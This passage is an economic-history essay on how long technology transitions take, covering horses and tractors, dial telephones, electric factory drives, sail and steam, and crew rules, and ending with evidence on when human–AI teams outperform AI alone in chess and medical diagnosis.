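By the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15% to 30% of the new power capacity that farmers acquired each year, except at the bottom of the Depression in 1932 and 1933. Tractors must have made up the other 70% to 85%. On the fitted curve, tractors did not reach 70% of the stock until about 1941, or 85% until about 1948, so their share of purchases was about 15 to 20 years ahead of their share of the stock. The two sets of figures rate tractor power differently, and the one for new capacity gives tractors a higher rating, but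 Olmstead and Rhode say that using the same rating would hardly change the gap.

Cheap horses also slowed the switch to tractors. After allowing for inflation, a grown horse cost less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915. Tractors reduced the demand for horses and lowered the price of feed, because land that had fed horses could now grow crops for sale. This made it cheaper for farmers to keep using horses. In the four southern states with the late midpoint, only 1.3% of farms had a tractor in 1925, but horse prices had already halved since 1920. Some Californian tractor dealers shipped the horses they took in part-exchange to the South. Horse prices there fell just as tractors suited to cotton were coming onto the market.

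Trainees and new recruits are an occupation's nearest equivalent to colts. If employers stop recruiting for a job that AI can do, the number of people in it may fall slowly for decades, as in the insurance office described earlier, but the change would appear first in recruitment figures. Those figures can also mislead, since hiring falls in any recession, and horse breeding recovered slightly in the mid-1930s before it fell again.

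### How fast a stock can turn over

The lag between purchases and stock depends mainly on how long the old units last. Suppose the total stock stays the same size and every buyer switches to the new technology at once. Two simple rules for retiring old units then give very different results. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014) describes both for tractors.

Under the first rule, owners scrap every unit after exactly L years. If the units' ages are evenly spread, owners replace 1/L of the stock each year, so the new technology's share after t years is t/L. That share takes 0.8L years to rise from 10% to 90%.

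Under the second rule, every old unit has the same chance of being retired each year, whatever its age, and the average life is L. The old share then decays exponentially, and the new share after t years is 1 − e^(−t/L). The new share reaches 10% after L·ln(10/9) years and 90% after L·ln(10) years, so the rise from 10% to 90% takes L·ln(9), or about 2.2L, years.

| Share of the stock that is new | Years needed: every unit lasts 15 years | Years needed: random retirement, 15-year average |
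|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 10.4 |
| 90% | 13.5 | 34.5 |
| 99% | 14.9 | 69.1 |
| From 10% to 90% | 12 | 33 |

The average life is the same in both columns, but the second takeover time is almost three times as long, because a few lucky units survive for decades. A forecaster who knows only the average life of the old equipment does not yet know the takeover time. Survival figures by age are much more useful. (The second column's 33 years matches the tractor's takeover time only by coincidence, since farmers did not all switch at once.)

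Horses were probably closer to the first rule than to the second. Animals wear out with age, and the large number born in the late 1910s died off over a fairly short period, which helped lower the average age of the herd in the late 1930s. Farmers could have sped up the change by slaughtering animals early, but they rarely did. Only 6% of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940 went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. Olmstead and Rhode attribute this partly to affection for the animals.

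Growth also shortens the takeover time. If the stock grows by a fraction g each year and all the additions are new technology, the old technology's share shrinks at a rate of 1/L + g. Farm horsepower grew by about 3.3% a year between 1920 and 1960. With random retirement and an average life L of 15 years, that growth would cut the takeover time from 33 years to 22.

Tractor buyers switched to rubber tyres very quickly. Allis-Chalmers introduced them on its new tractors in 1932, and within six years 95% of new American tractors had them. About seven years later, in 1945, only 72% of the wheeled tractors in use had them, even though farmers could fit them to old machines.

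### Farms that kept both

Many farms did not go straight from horses to tractors. Census samples show what power farms had of their own.

| Year | Animals only | Both | Tractors only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 53.0% | 18.6% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| 1945 | 38.8% | 25.0% | 9.5% | 26.8% |
| 1950 | 30.5% | 23.7% | 23.2% | 22.6% |
| 1954 | 17.4% | 20.4% | 37.6% | 24.7% |

In 1940, four out of five farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules. In the northern plains and the western corn belt, the share of all farms with both reached 53% in 1945. By 1954, only about a third of American farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules.

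Farmers kept both horses and tractors mainly because early tractors could do only some of the work. They were good at ploughing, which took about 60% of the power a wheat farm needed in a year, according to *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* (White 2008). Farmers often kept one or two extra horses just for the ploughing season. A tractor could replace those horses, but its weight, low body and big steel wheels made it useless for weeding between rows of growing maize or cotton. It was also poor at hauling loads, so farmers sold the spare horses and kept the rest.

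Manufacturers removed these limits one at a time. From 1922, International Harvester offered a power take-off, a rotating shaft that let the engine drive the machine being towed. Its Farmall, which went on general sale in the mid-1920s, was tall enough to pass over growing crops. Rubber tyres made tractors suitable for hauling, and in 1934 a smaller model came out that owners of one-horse farms could afford. General-purpose tractors like the Farmall rose from 38% of sales in 1935 to 85% in 1940. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that most farms no longer needed horses by the early 1940s, yet well over half of farms still had some in 1945.

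Gross (2018), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, separates the number of users from the number of uses. Tractors spread quickly in the few jobs they suited, and then their spread stalled until the technology became more general. A curve fitted to the early figures may therefore show how fast tractors were taking over ploughing, but not when they would be able to weed maize. The forecaster has to estimate separately when the machine will be able to do the remaining tasks.

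The share of farms with both kinds of power rose and then fell, so no single S-shaped curve can describe it. Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979) faced the same problem in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* when more than two fuels were competing. In their model, a technology grows along one logistic curve, levels off and then declines along another as newer ones replace it. Work done by people alone, by human–AI teams and by AI alone could follow a similar sequence. If so, the number of teams could grow rapidly even if they later disappear.

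### Wages, quality and the price of a horse

Economic historians long thought that farmers had been too slow to buy tractors. Sally Clarke estimated that for every corn-belt farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one but had not. Manuelli and Seshadri tested whether the delay needs a special explanation, such as a lack of credit or information. In their model, farmers can rent everything they need in perfect markets and always choose the most profitable mix of land, labour, horses and tractors. When they put in the actual wages, prices and interest rates from 1910 to 1960, and their own estimate of tractor quality, the number of tractors in the model closely followed the real number.

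In Manuelli and Seshadri's model, low early quality and low wages slowed the adoption of tractors. Tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, while the inflation-adjusted price of the average tractor rose only modestly. Wages mattered because working with horses takes a lot of labour, which makes it expensive when wages are high. Real farm wages were flat until about 1930, fell by half by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. When wages were held at their 1910 level, the model had about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. Holding quality at its 1910 level instead produced a severe shortfall, especially after 1940.

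They also held horse prices at their 1910 level, and this made hardly any difference. This directly challenges Olmstead and Rhode's view that cheap horses delayed the tractor. Buying the horse was a small part of the cost of working with horses, and most of the rest was labour and feed. But Olmstead and Rhode's argument also includes cheaper feed, which the model counts as a separate operating cost, so the experiment seems to test only part of their argument.

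The model's close fit is also less impressive than it looks. Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of its parameters to match the number of tractors relative to output in 1910 and 1960, so only the path between those years tests the theory. The result depends heavily on tractors and horses being close substitutes. The model performs worst on horses after 1940, when it predicts a much faster decline than really happened. This error is to be expected, because the model assumes that farmers rent exactly as many animals as they want each year, when in reality they owned old ones that cost little to keep.

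The two accounts are therefore more compatible than they first appear. Wages and quality better explain when farmers bought tractors, while the slow turnover of a durable stock better explains why the horses stayed so long. Olmstead and Rhode's statistics support this reading. In their comparison of states, the falling cost of tractors and fuel relative to wages explained about 22% of the growth in ownership between 1920 and 1960, and larger farms explained about 8%. Most of the rest was associated with the passage of time, which includes improvements in quality that they could not measure directly.

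The takeover would probably have taken much less than 33 years if the tractor had arrived in finished form, or if wages had doubled in the 1920s instead of the 1940s. The curve doesn't show that the duration depended on these conditions, which matters when using the 33 years as a forecast.

### Where curve fitting goes wrong

A fit based on early figures is unreliable. A forecaster in 1930 who had only the first two horsepower estimates would have found a takeover time of 26 years and expected tractors to reach 90% in 1945. They reached that share in about 1952. Adding the 1940 figure would have corrected most of the error, giving 32 years and a date of 1951, but by 1940 the replacement was already two thirds complete.

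The ownership figures would have misled the forecaster more. Extending the growth between 1920 and 1925 predicts that 93% of farms would have a tractor in 1959, but only 72% did. Marchetti and Nakicenovic warn about this early stage. New technologies often spread very fast at first because investors fund growth out of faith in the product, then slow down at a market share of about 2% or 3%, when the business has to support itself. They found that natural gas could keep up its early pace until it had 10% of the market.

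Shocks can change the rate of replacement at any stage. The slope for tractors was 0.171 in the 1920s, 0.102 in the 1930s and just under 0.14 in the next two decades. The 1920s slope alone implies a takeover time of 26 years, and the 1930s slope implies 43. The Depression left farmers with little money and made labour cheap, and during the Second World War the government limited how many tractors could be built. Wars can also speed up a replacement. Synthetic rubber was the main outlier among Fisher and Pry's cases because of the huge wartime effort to produce it. A range based on different decades, such as 26 to 43 years, is a more realistic forecast than the single figure of 33.

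A different error is to assume that the new technology will eventually reach 100%. Between 1940 and 1954, about a quarter of farms had neither tractors nor animals, and many of them probably hired a contractor. Tractor ownership among all farms rose from 23% to 58% in those years, which implies a takeover time of 40 years. Among farms that had some power of their own, it rose from 30% to 77%, which implies 30 years. Zvi Griliches addressed this problem in his 1957 work on hybrid maize by estimating a separate ceiling for each region, as Stokey (2018) explains in *Technology Diffusion*. But a ceiling can change over time. By 1969, 81% of American farms had a tractor, more than would have been possible if a quarter of farms had remained without any power of their own.

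The last few percent of a replacement can also behave differently from the rest. The fitted curve puts tractors at 99% of farm power in about 1970, which is reasonable for ploughing. But American farms had more horses in 1999 than in 1960, almost all for recreation, so a count of horses would have suggested that the old technology was recovering.

Some replacements stop long before that point. Fisher and Pry assumed that once a new technology had taken a few percent of the market, it would take the rest. Marchetti and Nakicenovic used that assumption in 1979 to project a fairly rapid end to coal as a primary source of energy, but coal still supplied about a quarter of the world's primary energy in the early 2020s. Fisher and Pry also listed plastic replacing metal in cars, with a takeover time of 16 years and a midpoint in 1981, though cars are still made mostly of metal.

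## Finding what keeps the old way going: telephone operators and other cases

A fitted curve shows how fast one technology replaces another but not why, so a forecaster cannot tell from the curve alone whether that speed will last. Tractors spread slowly because wages were low and the machines were still being developed. Other causes delayed the transitions in telephone exchanges, factories, ships and trains. The telephone exchange is especially well documented because one company dominated the industry and kept detailed records.

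### Ninety years to replace the operator

Early telephone operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic switch in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was a competitor's wife who was diverting his calls. AT&T, which came to run most American telephones, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. It replaced its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in June 1978. *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies* (Rinehart, 2024) dates the last hand-operated switchboard in the country to 1991, so the end date depends on whether one counts only AT&T or every company.

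AT&T therefore took 30 years to start and almost 60 more to finish. According to Feigenbaum and Gross, 32% of its telephones were on dial by 1930 and 60% by 1940. A logistic curve through those two points reaches 90% in about 1955 and 99% in about 1976. The very late finish on Catalina roughly fits this curve, so it needs no special explanation, unlike the late start and the slow pace.

### Why AT&T started late

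Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the late start to interdependence, the degree to which changing one task forces changes in the tasks around it. The operator who answered a call connected it, timed it and wrote the ticket for the bill. Other operators looked up numbers or helped callers who had misdialled or lost their connection. AT&T had designed its handsets, directories and prices on the assumption that an operator would handle every call.

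Even the telephone numbers were unsuitable for dialing. In a large city, a caller asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but the dial had only numbers. AT&T solved this by printing letters beside the digits, so that callers could dial the start of the exchange's name. It also had to rewire exchanges, sometimes in new buildings, and develop switchboards that let manual and automatic exchanges pass calls to each other. It hired temporary operators to work until the day of the changeover, and taught the public to dial through newspapers, radio and demonstrations. Some customers resented doing work the company used to do for them.

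The machines were also poor at first. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. The company did not start advising its regional subsidiaries to install it in large cities until about 1917. The 30-year delay therefore includes time spent improving the switch as well as time spent adapting the business, and we cannot tell from the records exactly how much time went to each.

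Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how interdependence can block a change that looks profitable. A firm carries out several activities, such as billing and emergency calls, which all involve one common task, switching. Automating a task lowers its running cost but requires a fixed investment. An activity also costs less when its own task and the common task are both manual or both automated.

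Suppose five activities each cost 1 cent per call before any savings. Automating a task saves 0.10 cents per activity, and a matching method saves 0.15 cents.

| What the firm automates | Cost of each activity | Cost per call |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 cents | 4.25 cents |
| Switching only | 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 cents | 4.50 cents |
| Switching and all five activities | 1 − 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.65 cents | 3.25 cents |

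Automating only the switching makes each call more expensive, because the firm saves 0.10 cents per activity but loses the 0.15 cents that came from matching methods. Automating everything saves one cent per call but requires six investments. If each costs $1,000 a year, the firm needs more than 600,000 calls a year to save money. A small firm would rationally stay manual, even though the machine does its task more cheaply than a person.

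Two changes can end the deadlock. The firm can grow until it passes 600,000 calls, or the machine can improve. If automating a task saved 0.20 cents instead of 0.10, automating the switching alone would cut the cost of a call to 4 cents and be worth doing by itself. (The published model also makes costs rise with the number of activities, which this example leaves out.)

The model shows that the explanation is coherent, but it doesn't estimate how much AT&T gained from matching methods. For evidence, Feigenbaum and Gross looked at who worked in the telephone industry before and after each town switched. They searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages for the switch dates and linked those dates to census records from 1910 to 1940. They then compared 261 smaller cities that had switched by 1940 with about 2,600 that had not.

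After the switch, the number of operators fell by about 36% relative to the other cities. (The estimate is 0.44 on a logarithmic scale, which the paper describes as nearly half.) The industry employed more clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers and managers, and fewer electricians. The remaining operators were older on average, probably because long-distance calls and enquiries needed more experience. These changes fit the claim that AT&T had to reorganise around the new switch, but they show only that reorganisation came with automation, and are weak evidence of how long the need to reorganise had delayed automation. The number of operators who remained also matters for measuring the mixed phase, because most of these cities were small enough to switch all their telephones in a single night, yet they kept well over half of the operators they would otherwise have had.

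The US Internal Revenue Service had the same problem when it began processing tax returns by computer in the 1960s. It had to create taxpayer identification numbers and move work from local branches to central offices. In both cases, the hardest task to automate was also the bottleneck that made automation attractive, because so much other work passed through it.

### Why small exchanges waited

Once AT&T had a method that worked, size largely determined which cities got it first. Feigenbaum and Gross ranked about 3,000 cities by 1910 population and checked which had at least one automatic exchange by 1940.

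| Rank by population | Share with an automatic exchange by 1940 |
|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 98% |
| 51 to 100 | 79% |
| 101 to 500 | 31% |
| All others | 7% |

Automation usually reaches large sites first because they can spread the fixed cost over more output. Large telephone exchanges were also harder to run by hand. Q subscribers have Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so an exchange with ten times as many subscribers has about a hundred times as many pairs to connect, and one with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion. Operators in big cities had to reach more of the switchboard and learn more exchange names, and calls passed through more people. In a village, one person could handle every call, so a machine saved little. Small exchanges became worth converting only as they grew and the equipment improved.

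The quadratic formula probably exaggerates the difference, since most pairs of subscribers never call each other. Some of the earliest buyers of Strowger's switch were small rural exchanges, owned by AT&T's competitors, that could not afford to staff a switchboard all night. So a machine can be worth its cost even at a very small site if the alternative is no service. The city data end in 1940, so they are only indirect evidence for the explanation over the following 38 years.

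Feigenbaum and Gross chose AT&T partly because the usual explanations for slow adoption did not apply to it. It could raise capital easily, and it had followed automatic switching closely since the early 1900s. It also made its own equipment, so no outside supplier could exploit its dependence. Regulators set its prices to allow a fair return on investment, which if anything encouraged it to buy machines. AT&T complained of a shortage of operators, but cities where more young women already had jobs did not switch any sooner. The Depression and a wartime copper shortage slowed the work, but not for long enough to explain decades of delay.

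A lack of competition is harder to dismiss. A rival might have forced AT&T to move faster, although splitting the market would have left each firm with fewer calls over which to spread the cost. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia made the same change between 1912 and 1991. The similar durations suggest that American regulation was not the main cause, but both networks were state monopolies, so they don't show what competition would have done.

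### Factories built around a shaft

AT&T put off the change until the whole system could switch. Many factory owners installed electric motors without changing anything else, but they gained little until they rebuilt their factories.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a steam-powered factory worked. One engine turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to rows of machines. The shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole building. The first electric factories replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts. A single motor drove 1,200 looms this way at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut.

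During the 1890s, some owners began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. A few fitted a motor to every machine, which was called unit drive. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead where the shafts had been, and stop one machine without stopping the others. Many owners reported that the new layout gave them 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. This gain was far larger than the fuel saving, since energy was only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs.

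Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for driving machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and about 78% in 1929. If the share kept rising at the same pace after that, the takeover time was about 35 years. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, say progress was slow before the 1920s largely because the old factories still worked. An owner with a sound multi-storey building full of shafts would have had to write it off to get the full benefit of electric motors. Electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914, and during the 1920s high wages and heavy investment in new plants made rebuilding worthwhile. Manufacturing productivity then grew by more than 5% a year, after three decades of growth below 1% a year.

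A forecaster looking only at engines would have missed this, because the buildings set the pace. The power figures also make the change look more complete than it was. They count a motor turning old shafts as electric, and they give extra weight to unit drive because it often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity for the same machines. One shoe factory in Maine still ran its machines from electrically driven shafts in 1962. Similarly, a firm that adds AI to an existing procedure will appear in surveys as an AI user long before it redesigns the work.

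### Ships that kept the long routes

Sailing ships lasted because steamships were worse on long voyages. A steamship had to carry its own coal, which took up space that could have held cargo. Longer voyages needed more coal, so steam was cheaper than sail only up to a certain distance, according to *Break-Even Distance between Sail and Steam, 1850-1890* in The Geography of Transport Systems. The economic historian C. Knick Harley estimated that in the early 1870s, moving a million ton-miles of cargo by steam cost £100 on a 1,000-mile voyage and £114 on a 10,000-mile one. That 14% difference mattered in bulk trades such as grain and coal, where customers cared more about price than speed.

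As engines came to burn less coal, the break-even distance grew and steam took over one route after another. For a while, steamships also created work for sailing ships, which carried coal to refuelling stations around the world. *The Collier Problem* quotes an estimate that the P&O company needed 170 sailing colliers to supply 50 steamships. The last big trade under sail, carrying grain from South Australia to Europe, was one of the longest. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Last Grain Race* (1950) puts the first leg alone, from Spencer Gulf to Cape Horn, at about 6,000 miles.

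Sailing ships also improved during the 19th century, and many writers have assumed that competition from steam was the reason. They use the term "sailing ship effect" for any old technology that improves when a new one threatens it. Historians disagree about whether this happened to sailing ships. Mendonça (2013), in *The "sailing ship effect"*, found that builders had modernised sailing ships before steam became a serious competitor. De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2023), in *Is the "sailing-ship effect" misnamed?*, analysed new statistics and concluded that the effect was real.

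*Leader-follower dynamics in real historical time* (Damásio and Mendonça, 2022) studied the average size of British sailing ships and steamships from 1865 to 1914. Standard tests found no evidence that changes in one helped to predict changes in the other. A more flexible method found a link by sorting the data into five states and looking for patterns in the moves between them. But fifty years of annual figures is a small sample for this method, and size is only one kind of improvement, so whether improvements in one type of ship influenced the other remains open.

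No one disputes that the old technology may also improve, so it is unsafe for a forecaster to compare a machine's expected performance in ten years with what people can do today. The cause of the improvement matters mainly for timing. If competition drives it, the improvement may not appear in the record until the new technology is already a threat.

### Crews that stayed after the work had gone

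Workers who already hold a job have good reason to defend it. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) found that young women who entered the labour market after their city's exchange went automatic were as likely to have jobs as earlier cohorts. But the operators who had been working when the exchange changed over were more likely, ten years later, to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working. Telephone operators could not stop the change, but some railway and airline crews delayed similar changes for decades.

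A fireman on a steam locomotive shovelled coal or managed the boiler. A diesel locomotive has no boiler fire, but in 1937 the American railways agreed with the firemen's union to keep a fireman on most diesels. A presidential commission recommended in 1962 that railways remove firemen from freight and yard engines, and in 1963 Congress sent the dispute to compulsory arbitration. The arbitrators allowed railways to phase out most of these jobs, but the union kept fighting until 1972, when the two sides agreed to let the remaining jobs disappear gradually. Diesels had reached 90% of the fleet in about 1957, so the dispute outlasted the main phase of steam's replacement by about 15 years.

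Aviation had a similar dispute. The Boeing 737 entered service in 1968 with a cockpit designed and certified for two pilots, but United Airlines flew it with three until the early 1980s because of its agreement with the pilots' union. In 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new generation of jets, and airlines soon stopped ordering cockpits with a third seat.

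In both cases, the unions argued that another person made the journey safer by keeping watch and helping in an emergency. The argument had some merit, and whether the job was still technically necessary was part of the dispute. The rules did little to slow the adoption of the machines, since diesels were worth buying even with a fireman aboard. Crew rules therefore prolong the period in which people work alongside the machine, though the number of machines may rise just as quickly. They also make it hard to fit a curve to employment, which stays level for years and then drops with a new agreement.

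### Why some replacements were quick

Almost none of these causes applied to hybrid maize, which took over Iowa's fields in four years. Farmers planted it with the same machines and sold the crop to the same buyers. They bought seed every year, so no old stock had to wear out, and they could try a few acres before committing the whole farm. Feigenbaum and Gross note, however, that it spread quickly only where it suited local conditions. Southern farmers waited years for breeders to develop varieties that grew well there.

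Antibiotics spread quickly in the 1940s and 1950s for similar reasons. A doctor prescribed penicillin in much the same way as any other drug, and a village practice could use it as easily as a city hospital. Penicillin was also far better than the alternatives for many infections, so doctors had little reason to keep using the older treatments.

Neither case involved replacing a worker with a machine, which limits the comparison. Washing machines replaced labour, but laundry, unlike telephone switching, was separate from other work. Feigenbaum and Gross cite the same distinction in the economics of AI. Software that flags suspicious card payments fits into a bank's existing process, whereas a retailer that wants to ship goods before customers order them has to redesign the whole business. The bank and the retailer could have very different mixed phases even if they used the same AI model.

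### A checklist for a forecaster

Rinehart suggests asking how any use of AI depends on the firm's other processes. The other cases add four questions. In the table, "middle" means the takeover time, from 10% to 90%, and "tail" means everything after that.

| Cause | Question to ask | Evidence that would answer it | What it usually lengthens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | If AI did this task tomorrow, what else would have to change? | A list of the people and systems that use the task's output; trials that saved time but not money | The wait before the start, and the middle |
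| Scale | What is the smallest site where it pays? | Set-up cost per site; the share of work done at small sites | The tail, or the middle if small sites do much of the work |
| Old assets | What would the owner have to write off? | Ages of buildings, equipment and software; expiry dates of contracts; whether new sites adopt before old ones | The middle |
| Cases where people do better | Which cases are they, and is their number shrinking? | Results broken down by type of case, for several years | The tail, unless these cases are common |
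| Rules | Who must be present by law, contract or insurance policy? | Statutes, union agreements and their renewal dates | Either, often as a plateau followed by a sudden drop |

Any such forecast should also include wages and the price of the old equipment, which both affected how quickly farms adopted tractors. Rules can also shorten a transition, as they did when emission limits required a catalytic converter in every new American car. Some of these causes may not apply to AI because it is software, but that has to be judged for each use.

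A cause that holds back less than 10% of the work lengthens only the tail, because the new technology can still reach 90% on time. If it holds back more, the takeover time grows too. By this test, scale slowed the middle of the telephone transition as well as its tail. In 1940, when 40% of AT&T's telephones were still manual, 43.5% of Americans lived in rural areas. They had fewer telephones per person than city dwellers, but small exchanges probably still accounted for well over 10% of the total.

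Suppose a company runs 100 clinics and wants AI to answer their appointment calls. Twenty large clinics receive 70,000 calls a year each, and 80 small ones receive 7,500 each, which is 30% of the total. The system costs $30,000 a year per clinic and saves $2 a call, so it saves money only at clinics that receive more than 15,000 calls a year. The large clinics can install it immediately, but the small ones must wait until the cost falls below $15,000. If the cost falls by 20% a year, that takes about four years, and the company cannot have AI answering 90% of its calls before then.

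If the small clinics received only 5% of the calls, the same wait would affect only the tail. Suppose the law also lets patients ask for a person, and 6% of those who call the large clinics do so. That alone would also affect only the tail. Together, the two causes keep 10.7% of calls from AI, so its share stays below 90%. A forecaster who checked each cause separately and dismissed both as minor would put the end of the mixed phase up to four years too early.

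## Testing whether people still improve on AI alone

Researchers can use experiments to measure one cause on that checklist, the cases where people do better than machines. They give the same tasks to people alone, AI alone and human–AI teams, and compare the scores. Once the teams no longer score higher than AI alone, people have stopped improving the work, at least in the respects the test measures. Employers may keep paying them for years afterwards, but forecasters can use the result to identify when the reason for a team has gone.

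### Three groups, on equal budgets

Many studies include only two of the three groups, which can hide part of the result. Suppose doctors diagnose 70% of cases correctly, doctors with AI 80%, and AI alone 88%. A study without the AI-alone group would report that working with AI raised doctors' accuracy by ten percentage points, but would miss that the AI was eight points more accurate without the doctors.

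More often, evaluators leave out the team. Haupt and Brynjolfsson, in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, point out that developers commonly test AI systems with no people involved. They want more "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve the tasks together. (The term comes from chess, where a centaur is a player assisted by a computer.)

The groups should also have equal budgets. If a person's check costs $5 per case and one AI run costs 50 cents, the team spends $5.50 per case. The AI alone should then get $5.50, enough for eleven runs and a vote among the answers.

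A single test soon goes out of date, so the researchers need a stock of unpublished cases to use on each new model. Retesting the team takes more work than retesting the AI alone, but they need to do both because people may trust a new model more or less than the old one. The forecaster can then plot the team's lead over the AI against the date to see how fast the lead is shrinking.

### How overruling the AI lowers the score

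A person who always accepts the AI's answer leaves its accuracy unchanged. A person adds errors by overruling the AI when it is right. Suppose a checker corrects 40% of the AI's mistakes but also overrules 3% of its right answers. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases as the AI improves and both rates stay the same.

| AI alone: right answers | Mistakes corrected | Right answers spoiled | Team: right answers | Effect of the checker |
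|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 80 | 24 | 856 | +56 |
| 900 | 40 | 27 | 913 | +13 |
| 930 | 28 | 28 | 930 | 0 |
| 970 | 12 | 29 | 953 | −17 |
| 990 | 4 | 30 | 964 | −26 |

The checker stops helping when the AI's accuracy passes 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.03), or 93%. The team's score keeps rising throughout the table, so a manager who looked only at that score would see no reason to remove the checker. In practice, the turning point could come earlier, because a better AI's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot and people pay less attention to a machine that is rarely wrong. It could come later if the checker learns to intervene less.

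Small effects like these are hard to detect. In the second row, the checker adds 1.3 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gain, researchers would need about 3,000 cases, even if they scored both the AI's first answer and the team's final answer on each case. Few studies are that large.

On some questions, the forecasting test ForecastBench shows forecasters the current prediction market price, which is itself a forecast. *The copier line* reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it. Most would have done better by copying the price. The forecasters include AI systems, so people aren't the only ones who depart from a better source.

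### Chess

Chess has the longest record of people and computers playing both separately and together. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½. Kasparov then promoted matches in which both players had a computer, and played the first against Veselin Topalov in June 1998. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier.

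In 2005 a website began running "freestyle" chess tournaments, which allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first one using three computers, in a field that included grandmasters. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov recalled that teams of people and machines had dominated even the strongest computers, including the purpose-built Hydra. Hydra itself beat Michael Adams, one of the world's best players, 5½ to ½ in 2005. So by then people alone were far weaker than the best machines, but a well-run team was still stronger than either. The amateurs were skilled mostly at deciding which positions the computers should examine and which program's analysis to trust.

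It is much less clear when this stopped being true. The main series of freestyle tournaments ended in 2008. The economist Tyler Cowen, who had written enthusiastically about freestyle chess, suggested in November 2013 that the turning point might be approaching. A year later the writer Kevin Kelly reported that human-computer teams had won 53 games in a 2014 tournament and computers alone had won 42, but those totals are hard to interpret without knowing how many games each side played. In December 2017 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaZero, which learned without studying human games, had beaten the leading program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. This showed that machines alone could still improve a great deal, but the match did not include a human-computer team.

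Commenters on *Cyborg Periods* disagreed about whether people still contribute anything in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers. One cited an online discussion in which players said that teams of people and computers were still better than computers alone. Another replied that the discussion relied on a 2016 interview, and that ratings cannot settle the matter because computers earn theirs in tournaments against each other on identical hardware. The same commenter guessed that spending $1 million on computing instead of on the human player would get better results, and so placed chess in the AI period for most practical purposes. Nobody in the exchange had a result from an equal-budget test of this kind.

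Nearly all games in recent correspondence world championship finals have ended in draws, which makes it harder to tell whether people still improve on computers alone. If perfect play leads to a draw, a human-computer team and a computer alone that both play almost perfectly will get the same score, whatever the person contributes. A third commenter proposed that the AI period will begin only when correspondence chess becomes so dull that players give it up, but that would measure players' interest in the game more than whether they improve the computer's play.

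Estimates of how long people and computers were stronger together therefore differ widely. Counting from 1998, the period lasted about 15 years if it ended when Cowen suspected, 19 if it ended with AlphaZero, and at least 28 if correspondence players still help. One commenter was puzzled by an interview in which the podcaster Sam Harris apparently put it at fifteen days. For games at ordinary speeds, 10 to 20 years seems reasonable. The upper end is weakly supported because organisers stopped holding the tournaments that would have shown when the advantage disappeared.

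### Experiments before the current models

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, covers 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people, AI and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread in scores), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

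The average combines two opposite results. When people alone did better than the AI, the team beat the people by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI alone did better, the team did worse than the AI by 0.54. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the team 69%. People who can do a task well can apparently also tell when to trust the AI.

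Teams of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone when making decisions. They seemed to do better when creating things such as text, although only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. The overall comparison is slightly unfair to teams, because the better of two noisy scores tends to be a lucky one, which sets the standard too high. The experiments mostly tested systems that are now obsolete, so they are better evidence about how people use advice than about whether people still add anything.

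In two later trials, doctors using a language model did worse than the model alone at diagnosis and about as well as it at managing patients' care. Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose in a trial published in 2024. Those with OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. In a 2025 trial by the same group, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients' care. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points, to about the same level as GPT-4 alone.

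Members of the public did much worse. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems. The AI models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full description. People who consulted the same models identified one in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who didn't use them. Those using the models often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the replies. The person controls what the AI sees, so a strong AI can fail in a team even if the person would have accepted a correct answer.

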